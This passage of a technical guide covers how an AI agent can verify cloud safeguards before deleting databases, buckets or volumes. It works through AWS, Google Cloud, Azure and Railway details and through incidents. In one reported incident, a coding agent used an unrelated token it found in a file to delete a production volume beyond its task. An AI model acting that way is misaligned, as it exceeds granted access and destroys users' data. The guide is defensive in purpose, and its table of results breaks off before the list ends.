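- `aws rds describe-db-instances` returns `InstanceCreateTime`. The duplicates were about an hour old, so an earlier date on the database would have shown that it wasn't one of them.
- The same response includes `DeletionProtection`. It must have been off, or RDS would have rejected the request.
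- `aws rds describe-db-snapshots --snapshot-type manual` would have shown whether any copy existed that didn't depend on the database. Apparently none did, because Grigorev set up independent backups only afterwards.

`SkipFinalSnapshot` and `DeleteAutomatedBackups` are part of a delete request, not settings of the database, so AWS couldn't have shown the agent their values before the deletion. For a database managed by Terraform, those values exist beforehand only in Terraform's configuration and state, as `skip_final_snapshot` and `delete_automated_backups`. An agent has to check them there as well as querying AWS.

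Grigorev blames himself for the incident and writes that he relied too much on the agent and the backups. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, adds that Claude Code has settings that make it ask before certain actions, though some programmers prefer to let it proceed. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he concedes that someone could still remove it from the command line. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, which is the only one of these changes that tests whether a backup works.

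### Recovery through provider support

AWS tells customers who delete something by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days after the deletion request." In the DataTalks.Club case, recovery worked even though the customer could see no snapshots.

An agent still can't count on those six days when it estimates the damage a deletion would do. AWS says only "might", and states on the same page that customers can't recover automated backups they chose not to retain. No read call shows whether AWS holds a hidden copy of a particular database, so the agent can't check for one before it deletes. The restore also depends on people. Grigorev had to pay for faster support, explain the case by phone and wait while his platform was down for a day. His one successful restore doesn't show how often such requests succeed.

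An agent that finds it has deleted the wrong database should tell its user at once and give the database's identifier, region and the time of the deletion request, so that someone can open a support case while AWS may still have a copy.

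## When the agent may not read the setting, or the answer is ambiguous

An agent's credentials may let it delete a resource but not read the settings that protect it, much as the owner of the DataTalks.Club database couldn't see a snapshot that AWS's support staff could. The agent then has to work out what a refused request or an empty response means.

### Permission to delete without permission to check

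A cloud administrator lists the actions that an identity may take, and the provider refuses the rest. Suppose a team wants an agent to delete old files from an S3 bucket. The administrator allows `s3:ListBucket` and `s3:DeleteObject`, and the job runs without errors. Nobody notices that the agent can't check whether the bucket keeps earlier versions.

These are the permissions for the main storage checks, according to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, Google Cloud and Microsoft:

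| What the agent wants to read | Permission it needs |
|---|---|
| S3 versioning status | `s3:GetBucketVersioning` |
| S3 lifecycle rules | `s3:GetLifecycleConfiguration` |
| S3 default lock for new files | `s3:GetBucketObjectLockConfiguration` |
| S3 retention on one object version | `s3:GetObjectRetention` |
| S3 legal hold on one object version | `s3:GetObjectLegalHold` |
| Google bucket's versioning, soft-delete and retention policies | `storage.buckets.get` |
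| Azure blob service properties | `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/read` |

The S3 operation that reads a bucket's default lock is `GetObjectLockConfiguration`, but the permission it requires is `s3:GetBucketObjectLockConfiguration`. A policy that lists the operation's name instead doesn't grant access.

An agent whose policy allows every S3 action may still be unable to check a bucket's settings. An S3 policy applies only to the resources it lists, and `arn:aws:s3:::my-bucket/*` covers the files in a bucket but not the bucket itself. Versioning, lifecycle rules and the default lock are set on the bucket. An agent with `s3:*` on only that ARN can therefore delete any file, and any old version whose ID it knows, but can't check whether versioning is on.

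Azure's built-in Avere Operator role, which is for running a file-caching cluster, has the same gap. It allows deleting containers and blobs, but Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage* doesn't list `blobServices/read` among its permissions. An agent with only that role could delete a container but couldn't look up either soft-delete window.

### What each answer means

| Answer to a read call | Example on S3 | State of the safeguard | Wrong account or region? |
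|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a value | `Status` is `Enabled` | as reported | possible if the name is wrong |
| Success with an empty body | versioning query | off | likely to matter for lists of databases or snapshots |
| Success with one field missing | file details without a lock mode | unknown, unless the agent has permission to see the field | possible if the name is wrong |
| Configuration not found | `ObjectLockConfigurationNotFoundError` | off | possible if the name is wrong |
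| Access denied | `AccessDenied` | unknown | possibly the wrong account |
| Resource not found | `NoSuchBucket` | unknown | possible, as is a misspelt name |
| Redirect or wrong endpoint | `PermanentRedirect`, `IncorrectEndpoint` | unknown | wrong region |
| Unsupported operation | `NotImplemented`, `MethodNotAllowed` | unknown | usually not |
| Timeout or overload | `RequestTimeout`, `SlowDown` | unknown | no |

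An empty versioning answer means "off" even when it comes from a storage system that imitates S3 and has no versioning at all.

The HTTP status number is too coarse for these distinctions. S3 returns 404 for `NoSuchBucket` and for `ObjectLockConfigurationNotFoundError`, so a script that treats every 404 as "no lock" would give that answer for a bucket that doesn't exist. It returns 403 for `AccessDenied` but also for `RequestTimeTooSkewed`, which means the clock on the agent's machine is wrong. A timeout and an expired login token both produce a 400. AWS's *Error responses* describes the error code as meant for programs, so an agent should check that code instead of the status number.

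On Azure, a 404 can hide a permission problem. Microsoft used to return 404 when a program called certain storage operations with a token from Entra ID, its sign-in service. Chen (2025), in *Azure Storage APIs gain Entra ID and RBAC support*, announced that these operations now accept such tokens and return 403 if the caller lacks permission. She recommends that programs that relied on the 404 handle both codes. According to Microsoft, Azure also answers a failed anonymous request with 404 if the storage account allows public access and the request uses a service version older than 2019-12-12. An agent that fails to send its credentials could therefore conclude that a container is already gone.

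Missing fields can also make the answer ambiguous. S3's HeadObject request returns a file's details, including its lock, but AWS's *objectLockMode* notes that S3 includes the lock mode only if the caller has `s3:GetObjectRetention`. The request succeeds either way. According to AWS's *objectLockLegalHoldStatus*, the legal hold field is also missing if nobody has ever placed a hold on that version, so the agent can't tell whether there has never been a hold or it lacks permission to see one. The dedicated calls, `get-object-retention` and `get-object-legal-hold`, are better because they return an error when the permission is missing.

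Depending on the setting, "off" can mean less protection or more. Files in a bucket without object lock have less protection, but if the bucket has no lifecycle configuration, S3 keeps noncurrent versions until someone deletes them, which is best for an owner who may need to restore one. Wrongly reading lifecycle rules as off is therefore more dangerous than wrongly reading versioning as off, because it makes the deletion look safer than it is.

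An agent that is refused access may also look for other credentials that work, like the token in the Railway case. If it can't read a setting, it should ask someone who can rather than use other people's credentials.

### How a command turns "denied" into "off"

Often the provider's answer is clear and the agent's own command discards it. Suppose an agent wants to know how long a deleted file will stay in a versioned bucket, and runs this:

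```
aws s3api get-bucket-lifecycle-configuration \
  --bucket my-bucket 2>/dev/null || echo "no rules"
```

`2>/dev/null` discards error messages, and the part after `||` runs whenever the command fails. The agent therefore sees "no rules" whether the bucket has none, AWS denies access, the login has expired, the name is misspelt or the network is down. It then tells the user that S3 will keep the old version indefinitely, when a rule may erase it after one day.

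A corrected form accepts only the one error that really means there are no rules:

```
if out=$(aws s3api get-bucket-lifecycle-configuration \
    --bucket my-bucket \
    --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333 2>&1); then
  echo "RULES: $out"
elif grep -q NoSuchLifecycleConfiguration <<< "$out"; then
  echo "NO RULES"
else
  echo "UNKNOWN: $out"
fi
```

Every other failure now ends in `UNKNOWN`, with the error message attached so that the agent can tell its user which permission is missing. (The `--expected-bucket-owner` option guards against reading the wrong bucket.)

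Default values cause the same error in longer programs. A Python function that catches any AWS error and returns `False` will report that a database has no deletion protection when the program was denied permission to read the setting. `settings.get("deletionProtection", False)` also returns `False` if the field has a different name, as it does for Cloud SQL. A default of `None`, with a rule that `None` stops the deletion, avoids both mistakes.

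Counting a bucket's versions is risky too. If an agent pipes a version listing into `grep -c VersionId`, the command prints 0 both when the bucket is empty and when AWS refused the listing, because in either case no matching line reaches `grep`.

An unread second page has a similar effect. Most list calls return a limited number of results and a marker for fetching more, so an agent that finds no manual snapshot on the first page may still have one on a later page. According to AWS, if an account has an approved quota above 10,000 buckets, an S3 request for the whole bucket list at once fails with `InvalidRequest`. But a script that suppresses errors would turn that failure into an empty list. The tool that runs the agent's commands may also cut off long output before the relevant line.

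A query to the wrong region doesn't return an error. If a company keeps its databases in Ireland and the agent's command line defaults to Virginia, `aws rds describe-db-snapshots` succeeds and returns an empty list. The agent can catch this by looking for something it knows exists. If `aws rds describe-db-instances`, run with the same region and credentials, doesn't list the database the agent is about to delete, then the region or account is wrong, and the empty list doesn't show that the database has no snapshots. `aws sts get-caller-identity` shows which account the credentials belong to.

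### Checking that the bucket belongs to the right account

S3 finds a bucket by its name, so an agent that uses the wrong name can reach somebody else's bucket or a different one of the owner's. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* describes a developer who tests an application with a bucket in her testing account and forgets to change the bucket name when she deploys it. The application then writes production data to the test bucket without an error. The same mistake in a cleanup script would delete files from the wrong account.

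The `x-amz-expected-bucket-owner` header prevents this. The agent puts a 12-digit account number in it (or uses `--expected-bucket-owner` on the command line), and S3 compares the number with the bucket's actual owner. If they differ, the request fails with Access Denied, and S3 doesn't read or delete anything. The header also helps when the original owner has deleted a bucket and another customer has since taken its name.

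The account number should come from the user or from the project's deployment settings. If the agent copies it from `get-caller-identity`, the header only confirms that the bucket is in the account whose credentials the agent is using, and that could be the wrong account.

The header makes a refusal harder to interpret, because an account mismatch produces the same Access Denied error as a missing permission. An agent can usually tell the two apart by repeating the read call without the header. If the call succeeds, the agent has permission and the bucket belongs to a different account than expected. If AWS still denies access, the safeguard's state remains unknown. An agent should never try this with a delete request, because the deletion would go through if the mismatch had caused the error.

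A matching account number doesn't prove that the agent has the right bucket, because many companies keep test and production buckets in one account. The header also doesn't check the bucket's configuration. AWS says S3 ignores the header on some operations, including `ListBuckets` and everything in S3 Control, a separate interface for tasks such as batch jobs. An agent that starts a job there gets no error if the account is wrong.

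### Recoverable, but not by the agent

A successful check may show that the provider will keep the data after a deletion. The agent still can't promise to bring it back, because restoring takes permissions of its own:

| Way to restore | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|
| Copy an old S3 version back into place | `s3:GetObjectVersion` and `s3:PutObject` |
| Remove an S3 delete marker | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` |
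| Restore one soft-deleted Google object | `storage.objects.restore` and `storage.objects.create` |
| Restore many soft-deleted Google objects at once | the same two and `storage.buckets.restore` |
| Restore a deleted Azure container | `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/write` |

An agent with `s3:GetObject` can read current files, but it needs `s3:GetObjectVersion` to read old versions and `s3:ListBucketVersions` to find their IDs. If the owner encrypts the file with their own KMS key, the agent also needs `kms:Decrypt` for the old version and `kms:GenerateDataKey` for the new copy to copy the file back. An administrator grants these separately from the S3 permissions. S3 rejects a single copy request for an object larger than 5 GB, so the agent has to copy larger files in parts.

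AWS lists `s3:RestoreObject` as the permission to restore a copy of an archived object, meaning one that S3 keeps in slow, cheap storage. It does not let an agent undo its deletions, though an administrator might assume so from the name.

On Google Cloud, restoring a file over a live one with the same name also requires `storage.objects.delete`, which matters if an application has already written a new, empty file in place of the lost one. The `testIamPermissions` method takes a list of permissions and returns those the caller holds, and calling it requires no permission. An agent can use it to check for `storage.objects.restore` before deleting anything. On S3, downloading a noncurrent version tests permission to read it, but not permission to write the file back.

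If the agent in the cleanup example deletes `report.csv` by mistake from a versioned bucket, only someone with more permissions can restore it. Before deleting the file, the agent should therefore tell its user who can restore it and by when, because a user who is told only that the file is "recoverable" may assume the agent will restore it.

Azure also has separate permissions for deleting a blob, deleting a version of it, and permanently deleting a blob despite soft delete (`permanentDelete/action`). An agent for routine cleanup needs only the first.

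### Inventories, Terraform state, documentation and tags

When a provider refuses a read call, an agent may find the same information recorded elsewhere. Those records show what a person or program wrote down earlier, so their reliability depends on their age.

| Source | How old it may be | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Inventory report | a day to a week or more, as S3 produces reports daily or weekly | which object versions had locks when S3 compiled it |
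| Configuration history, such as AWS Config | minutes to a day, or longer if someone stopped the recording | a bucket's or database's settings at the recorded time |
| Terraform state | since Terraform last refreshed it, possibly months | which resources Terraform manages, and options such as `force_destroy` |
| Documentation | years | who owns the data and what it is for |
| Tags | since someone typed them | what the owner intended |

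A configuration history is the best of these. AWS Config records resource changes continuously or once a day, depending on how the owner has set it up, and timestamps each record. If the latest record is ten minutes old and shows versioning on, versioning is probably still on. But another script could have suspended it since then, so the agent should report the time of the record along with the setting.

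Terraform state is less authoritative than its exact values make it look. A value goes out of date as soon as someone changes that setting in the web console. Terraform corrects it at the next refresh, but a refresh uses the same read calls to the provider, so an identity that can't read the settings can't refresh them either. The state file may also be the wrong one, as in the DataTalks.Club deletion.

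A wiki page describing nightly backups doesn't prove that last night's backup worked, and a tag such as `backup=daily` doesn't create a backup by itself. Some backup services choose what to copy by tag. With those services, the tag indicates that a backup should exist, and the agent can look for it.

These weaker sources give the agent much better grounds for stopping a deletion than for going ahead with one. If a bucket has the tag `env=production`, or an old page describes it as the only copy of the company's invoices, the agent has a good reason to ask first. The tag `env=test` is weak evidence that deletion is safe, because the owner may have copied it from another bucket with the rest of the configuration. An unnecessary question takes the user about a minute to answer, but relying on a wrong tag can destroy their data. Similarly, an inventory that shows a lock can support a decision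 to stop, but one that shows no lock doesn't prove that the owner has no objection to the deletion.

### A role that can only check

The simplest remedy for a denied read call is to grant the missing permissions. For one S3 bucket, this policy is enough for the checks on versioning, lifecycle rules and locks:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
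        "s3:GetBucketVersioning",
        "s3:GetLifecycleConfiguration",
        "s3:GetBucketObjectLockConfiguration",
        "s3:ListBucketVersions"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::my-bucket" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:GetObjectRetention",
        "s3:GetObjectLegalHold"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::my-bucket/*" }
  ]
}
```

The policy needs two parts because the first four permissions apply to the bucket and the other two to the files in it. AWS classes the versioning, lock and legal hold permissions as read access. The policy leaves out `s3:GetObject`, which the HeadObject request would need, because it would also let the agent download the files. An agent in a different AWS account may still have trouble with the versioning query, since AWS states that only the bucket's owner can make it.

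On Google Cloud, `storage.buckets.get` lets the agent read a bucket's settings, and `storage.objects.list` lets it list the bucket's files. Google Cloud's soft-delete documentation recommends the Storage Admin role, but its instructions cover changing the policy as well as reading it. An administrator who grants that role so that an agent can check the soft-delete window also gives the agent `storage.buckets.update`, which lets it turn soft delete off.

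Azure's built-in roles are poorly suited to checking. The "Reader and Data Access" role can list a storage account's access keys, which give read and write access to all the data, even though Microsoft says the role doesn't allow its holder to delete the account or anything in it. It also lacks `blobServices/read`. Storage Account Backup Contributor has that permission, but it can also change the blob service settings and delete management locks. A custom role with `blobServices/read`, `containers/read` and `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/read` is safer.

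A read-only role can still expose sensitive information. A version listing shows the name, size and date of every file, including deleted ones, and a file name such as `layoffs-march.xlsx` may itself be confidential. Lifecycle rules and lock settings show an attacker which data is unprotected and how long the owner has to notice a loss. The `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` permission, which an agent needs to read termination protection, can also give it access to a server's startup script, which sometimes contains passwords.

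For an agent that can already delete the files, the extra exposure is small compared with the harm the checks can prevent. The case for granting read access is weaker when the agent works on only one folder of a shared bucket, because `storage.buckets.get` and the S3 bucket permissions expose settings for the whole bucket. The owner of such a bucket could instead run the checks through a small service that has the read-only role and returns only the versioning status and the restore deadline. The service must return "unknown" as a separate answer, or it will hide a permission denial from the agent, as `2>/dev/null` does.

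## How the answer changes with the deletion route, the account and the service tier

An agent with every read permission can still misjudge a retention window, because the window may depend on how the agent sends the delete request. This was true of Railway, which hosts applications and databases, until late April 2026. Railway stores a database's files on a volume, a disk attached to the service that runs the database. It kept a volume for 48 hours if someone deleted it in the web dashboard, but erased it immediately if a program deleted it with the API's `volumeDelete` operation.

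*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer's post on Railway's support forum, describes a Postgres database that wouldn't start because two volumes shared one mount path. On 13 April, the customer used the `volumeDelete` API call to delete one of them and mistakenly deleted the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window in Railway's documentation on volumes covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

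Railway's API documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the operation permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Each page was accurate for the deletion route it described, but a customer who had read only the page on volumes would have expected to have two days to undo the mistake.

Other statements from Railway described the 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes without mentioning that API deletions had none. Abdelwahab announced the grace period in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, and that spring a Railway employee described it to grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026) in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*.

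Simplified code in Abdelwahab's post suggests why deleting a volume through the API skipped the 48-hour delay that applied in the dashboard. The function that deletes a volume starts the delay only if the request specifies one and includes both a user and a patch ID, which identifies a batch of changes made in the dashboard. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. The post doesn't show the code behind `volumeDelete`, so this is only a likely explanation. But a Railway employee replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed that the API used a separate operation without the grace period.

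The dashboard also restricted destructive changes to administrators, who had to enter a two-factor code if the account used one.

### The PocketOS deletion

Eleven days after antjanlaban's mistake, an agent made the same call at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

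The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume. To do that it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used it to send this request:

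`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API didn't ask for any confirmation.

Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which a "mutation" is a request that changes something. Read-only requests usually use the same address and POST method, so filtering by method couldn't have distinguished them from the deletion.

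Railway also distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in one environment. The `volumeDelete` operation takes the volume's ID. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same ID. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives a similar caution. The agent could have checked with two read queries in Railway's API, one that lists a project's volumes and another that returns the details of a volume instance. They would probably have shown that the volume belonged to production.

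Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens can be limited. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab, writing after the incident, lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment. He says this one covered the whole account, and concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious when users created tokens. A token for staging alone would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane's main complaint was that PocketOS couldn't make a token that managed domains without also being able to delete volumes, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one.

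The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though press reports give inconsistent dates. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he called 23 April the day before the incident. Live Science and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same article places 23 April one day before the incident. Leib (2026), in ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, probably counting from Crane's post instead of the deletion.

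### What PocketOS lost and recovered

Crane reported that deleting the volume had also deleted its backups, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying for the service but no longer had accounts in its database.

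Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway did later recover it. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch.

Most of the outage fell outside those 30 minutes. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces it with the date 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference. On either date, PocketOS got its data back at least two days after losing it.

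Crane's account of the backups matches what he could find out at the time. Railway's *Backups* states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the API call triggered a cascading delete, which also removes related records, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data whether or not they have set up any backups. Neither he nor Cooper makes clear which copy Railway restored from or how recent it was. Abdelwahab says only that the customer has all its data back.

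An agent still can't count on those off-site copies. The employee who answered grygoriiperkhun9075 wrote that, apart from the 48-hour window, Railway doesn't maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. When antjanlaban asked for any restore point, even a low-level copy from Railway's infrastructure, they were told only that the deletion was permanent. Perhaps Railway had no usable copy of that volume, or perhaps its support staff didn't know about the disaster backups or didn't offer them. Most customers don't have the widely read post or direct contact with the chief executive that PocketOS had.

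Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives customers the more cautious rule that if someone deletes the volume or the project, only off-site dumps survive. These are copies of the database that the customer exports and stores elsewhere. On RDS, a manual snapshot outlives the database, so taking one just before deletion may be sensible. A manual Railway backup taken just before an agent deletes a volume would be deleted with it. The agent should instead export the database with `pg_dump` and check that the file restores.

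The guide's script saves automatic dumps to a separate Railway bucket, but the instructions create that bucket inside the same project. If the agent might delete the project itself, a bucket in another project or with another company is safer.

### Checking the route as well as the resource

A retention window can depend on the deletion route as well as the resource, as it did at Railway, and documentation for one route doesn't cover another. Similarly, Azure has two operations for deleting a file share, and a management lock blocks only one of them.

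A read call may not show whether a deletion route has a retention window. Railway's API documentation lists queries for volumes, their instances, their backups and the backup schedules, but none for the retention window. Before the deletion, PocketOS's agent could have learned that `volumeDelete` had no window only from that operation's documentation. An agent should read the page on the exact operation it is about to call. If the page on the resource describes a window and the page on the operation doesn't mention one, it is safer to assume the operation has none.

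If one deletion route keeps the data and another doesn't, the agent should use the one that keeps it, even if that means asking a person to press a button in the dashboard. The choice of route may also add a human review. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's agent stages every destructive operation for the user to approve, whereas a coding agent with a token can call the API directly.

Railway has since removed this difference. Volume deletions through the API now also have a 48-hour window, and Railway delays deleting the backups too. Abdelwahab described the change on 28 April, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* listed it on 1 May.

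A language model's information about a provider may date from before or after such a change. An agent that still treats `volumeDelete` as permanent will be too careful, which does little harm. But an agent that relied on the 48-hour window in Railway's announcement when it called the API in early April would have lost the data.

The new window would have been long enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes. But if a company that closes at weekends lost data on a Friday evening, the window would end before the company reopened.

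### When a deleted volume is still listed

The longer window has caused a new misunderstanding, because a volume that Railway is keeping for 48 hours looks like one it failed to delete. In August 2026, a customer named meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that neither the command line nor the API could remove a leftover volume. The API returned `{"volumeDelete": true}`, yet the volume still appeared in every listing. The customer tried five approaches, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. An automated reply explained that the first deletion had worked and that Railway waits 48 hours before removing a volume that holds data. The customer agreed that this explained everything.

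An agent could easily make the same mistake of taking the listing as proof that the deletion failed. It may then do more damage by looking for a stronger command, a broader token or a way to delete the whole project. After a success response, it should check whether the provider is retaining the item before trying anything else.

For a soft-deleted Railway volume, `railway volume list` shows the restore deadline. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a support thread from July, gives an example in which the volume has the status `Ready` and the line `Deletes on: Jul 23 2026 8:23 PM +02:00`, so the deadline is 18:23 UTC. `Ready` is misleading because nobody can browse or use the volume in this state.

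The customer in that thread had deleted a development database's volume by mistake and tried to rescue it by attaching it to a service. The command reported success, but the customer still couldn't access the files and lost the data. An automated reply said that users restore a volume through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators when someone deletes it. Abdelwahab writes that the API now has an instant undo, which may offer another way. Until the agent finds that operation in the current documentation, it should assume that only a person with access to an administrator's mailbox can restore the volume, and tell its user to look for the email immediately.

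The email matters even more for a volume that isn't attached to any service. Railway's dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, and meirelon found that a detached volume therefore doesn't appear on the dashboard.

In the simplified code in Abdelwahab's earlier post, Railway sets a field called `deletedAt` to the scheduled erasure time when someone requests deletion, and clears it if someone cancels. Despite its name, the field may therefore hold a time up to 48 hours in the future. An agent should compare that value with the current time before reporting that the data is gone.

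### Defaults and limits set for a whole organisation

The same request can also give different results in two accounts with the same provider. Google Cloud's usual soft-delete window for a new bucket is seven days, but an organisation can use tags, which are labels attached to its resources, to change that default for new buckets or turn soft delete off. The agent therefore has to read the setting on the bucket itself, as it does with deletion protection on RDS, where the default depends on whether someone created the database in the console.

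An organisation can also restrict which soft-delete windows a bucket may have, through the constraint `constraints/storage.softDeletePolicySeconds`. In the forum post *'604800' violates constraint 'constraints/storage.softDeletePolicySeconds'*, KunalSapkal describes a short Python program that tried to create a bucket and specified only its name and region. Google Cloud rejected the request because the constraint didn't allow the default window of 604,800 seconds, or seven days.

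The error is confusing because the program never mentioned soft delete. It also doesn't show which values the organisation accepts. The person who replied on the forum took the constraint for a minimum, but a company that wants to avoid the storage charges might permit only zero. This command prints the rule that applies to a project:

```
gcloud resource-manager org-policies describe \
  constraints/storage.softDeletePolicySeconds \
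  --project=PROJECT_ID --effective
```

The forum reply then suggests setting `bucket.retention_period`, but that property controls the bucket's retention policy, which is separate from the soft-delete window. An agent that copied the suggestion would still get the error. If the request succeeded in a project with other rules, nobody could delete the bucket's new files for weeks.

An agent also shouldn't infer a bucket's window from the constraint. The bucket may predate the constraint, or administrators may have exempted its project. The constraint is most useful for predicting whether the agent can lengthen a window before a risky deletion.

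### Buckets and stores without versioning

Within one account, the effect of a delete can depend on the type of bucket. S3 has general purpose buckets and directory buckets, which are designed for very fast access. Directory buckets don't support versioning, so a plain DELETE erases the file. They don't support the versioning query either, so an agent that sends it gets an error and may record the answer as unknown. The agent can identify a directory bucket by its name, which always ends in `--x-s3`.

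On Azure, the available protection depends on whether the storage account has a hierarchical namespace, which `az storage account show` reports in the `isHnsEnabled` field. Microsoft has long offered soft delete but not blob versioning on such accounts. It sometimes adds features to them, so an agent should check the current list of supported features before relying on versioning, and otherwise count only on soft delete.

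Many other companies sell storage that accepts the same requests as S3. An agent can use the same `aws` command line with them by setting the `--endpoint-url` option or an environment variable to the other company's servers. For example, Railway's backup guide uploads database dumps to a Railway bucket with `aws s3 cp`. An agent that sees only the command could assume that it is using Amazon S3 and that Amazon's documentation applies.

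*GetBucketVersioning*, from the storage service Tebi, states as it stood in November 2024 that the service doesn't support versioning and implements the query only for compatibility. The query returns the same empty answer that S3 gives for a bucket that has never had versioning. On S3, an agent that gets this answer could offer to turn versioning on before the deletion, but that offer would be useless on Tebi.

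Permissions also differ. Tebi lets only callers with full control of a bucket query its versioning status, so a role that can check settings but not delete files, which is easy to create on AWS, wouldn't work there.

An agent can't tell from the label "S3-compatible" which of these features a store has. In *The Substitution Escrow Threshold*, Brandes (2026) found no neutral certification programme for S3 storage comparable to the one for Kubernetes, a system for running applications on groups of servers. An industry body reviews test results before it certifies a Kubernetes product. For S3, Amazon controls the reference, and other suppliers document for themselves how far they follow it. Ceph, a widely used storage system, lists differences from S3 in replication and access control.

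Brandes advises buyers to list the behaviours they depend on and check whether the compatibility claim covers each one. For a deletion, the list would include delete markers, permanent deletion by version ID, object locks, and the headers that make a request fail if the file has changed or the bucket belongs to someone else. A store that ignores a header it doesn't recognise would carry out the deletion anyway.

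If the documentation is unclear, the agent can test versioning with the owner's agreement. It uploads a test file to the bucket, replaces it with different content, deletes it without naming a version, and then tries to download both versions. If both come back intact, versioning works for plain deletes in that bucket. A success code from the request that turns versioning on would be much weaker evidence.

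### Windows that depend on the paid plan

The customer's plan can determine whether any backups exist. In August 2026, santiago-restrepo (2026) asked Railway, in *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, what had happened to two volumes in a project that had been idle since about February. When the customer came back on 26 August, all four services were still there, but both volumes were gone, and a query for soft-deleted volumes returned nothing. One of the missing volumes held the only copy of a database of automated workflows.

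According to an automated reply, both volumes appeared in the billing records until at least the May billing period. The customer's Hobby plan subscription then lapsed, and Railway removed the volumes before the customer subscribed again. The plan's backup limit, which the customer had read through the API as `volumes.maxBackupsCount`, was 0, so Railway had never made any backups. No employee confirmed this explanation in the thread, but it fits what the customer had observed. The files that grygoriiperkhun9075 lost had also disappeared around the time a subscription lapsed, in March.

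For customers whose plan includes scheduled backups, Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. They can also turn on point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks, but no earlier than the first full copy made after the feature was turned on.

Neon and Supabase, which also host Postgres databases, set how far back a customer can restore according to the plan. Providers change these limits when they change their prices, so a figure that a model learned in training may be out of date. The agent needs to check the account's plan and the provider's current page. It should then list the backups that exist, because an account that moved to a higher plan yesterday may be entitled to 30 days of history but have only one day of it.

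An agent asked to cut costs should make the same checks before it downgrades or cancels a plan, because the change may lead the provider to delete data or shorten the time for restoring it.

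## A procedure for checking before a deletion, with a worked example

Because a retention window can change with the deletion route, the account and the paid plan, an agent can't establish in general that a bucket or a database is safe to delete. It can only check one exact call against one exact target, in eight steps:

```
1  target = full ID, region or project, and owning account
   if no read call finds the target under that owner:
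       return UNKNOWN

2  call = the exact delete command, every option written out

3  removed = everything the call deletes, contents included
   if removed goes beyond what the user asked for:
       stop and ask

4  for each setting that could refuse the whole call:
       if it is on: return REFUSED

   for each item in removed:
5      for each safeguard that could keep a copy of the item:
           on, and covers this call -> add to copies
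           off, or doesn't cover it -> ignore
           read failed              -> add to unread
6      for each copy: find the restore deadline ("none" is allowed)
7      for each copy: find who has permission to restore it

       if some copy has a known deadline and restorer: RECOVERABLE
       else if copies or unread has an entry:          UNKNOWN
       else:                                           NOT RECOVERABLE

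   result = the worst result among the items

8  just before sending the call, repeat the reads that decided it
   if an answer has changed: start again
```

The agent identifies the call before checking the safeguards because the same safeguard can cover one call and not another. Step 3 catches the deletion of a parent, such as a project that holds more than the user mentioned. If a read fails in step 4, the agent continues the procedure on the cautious assumption that nothing will block the call.

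### The four results

| Result | When it applies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | a setting that is on will block the call | stops, reports the setting and leaves it on |
| Recoverable until a stated time, by a stated party | at least one copy survives, and the agent knows its deadline and who can restore it | may go ahead if the user asked for this deletion, and reports both facts |
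| Not recoverable | the agent read every safeguard that could apply, and none covers the call | asks for explicit approval or proposes a safer call |
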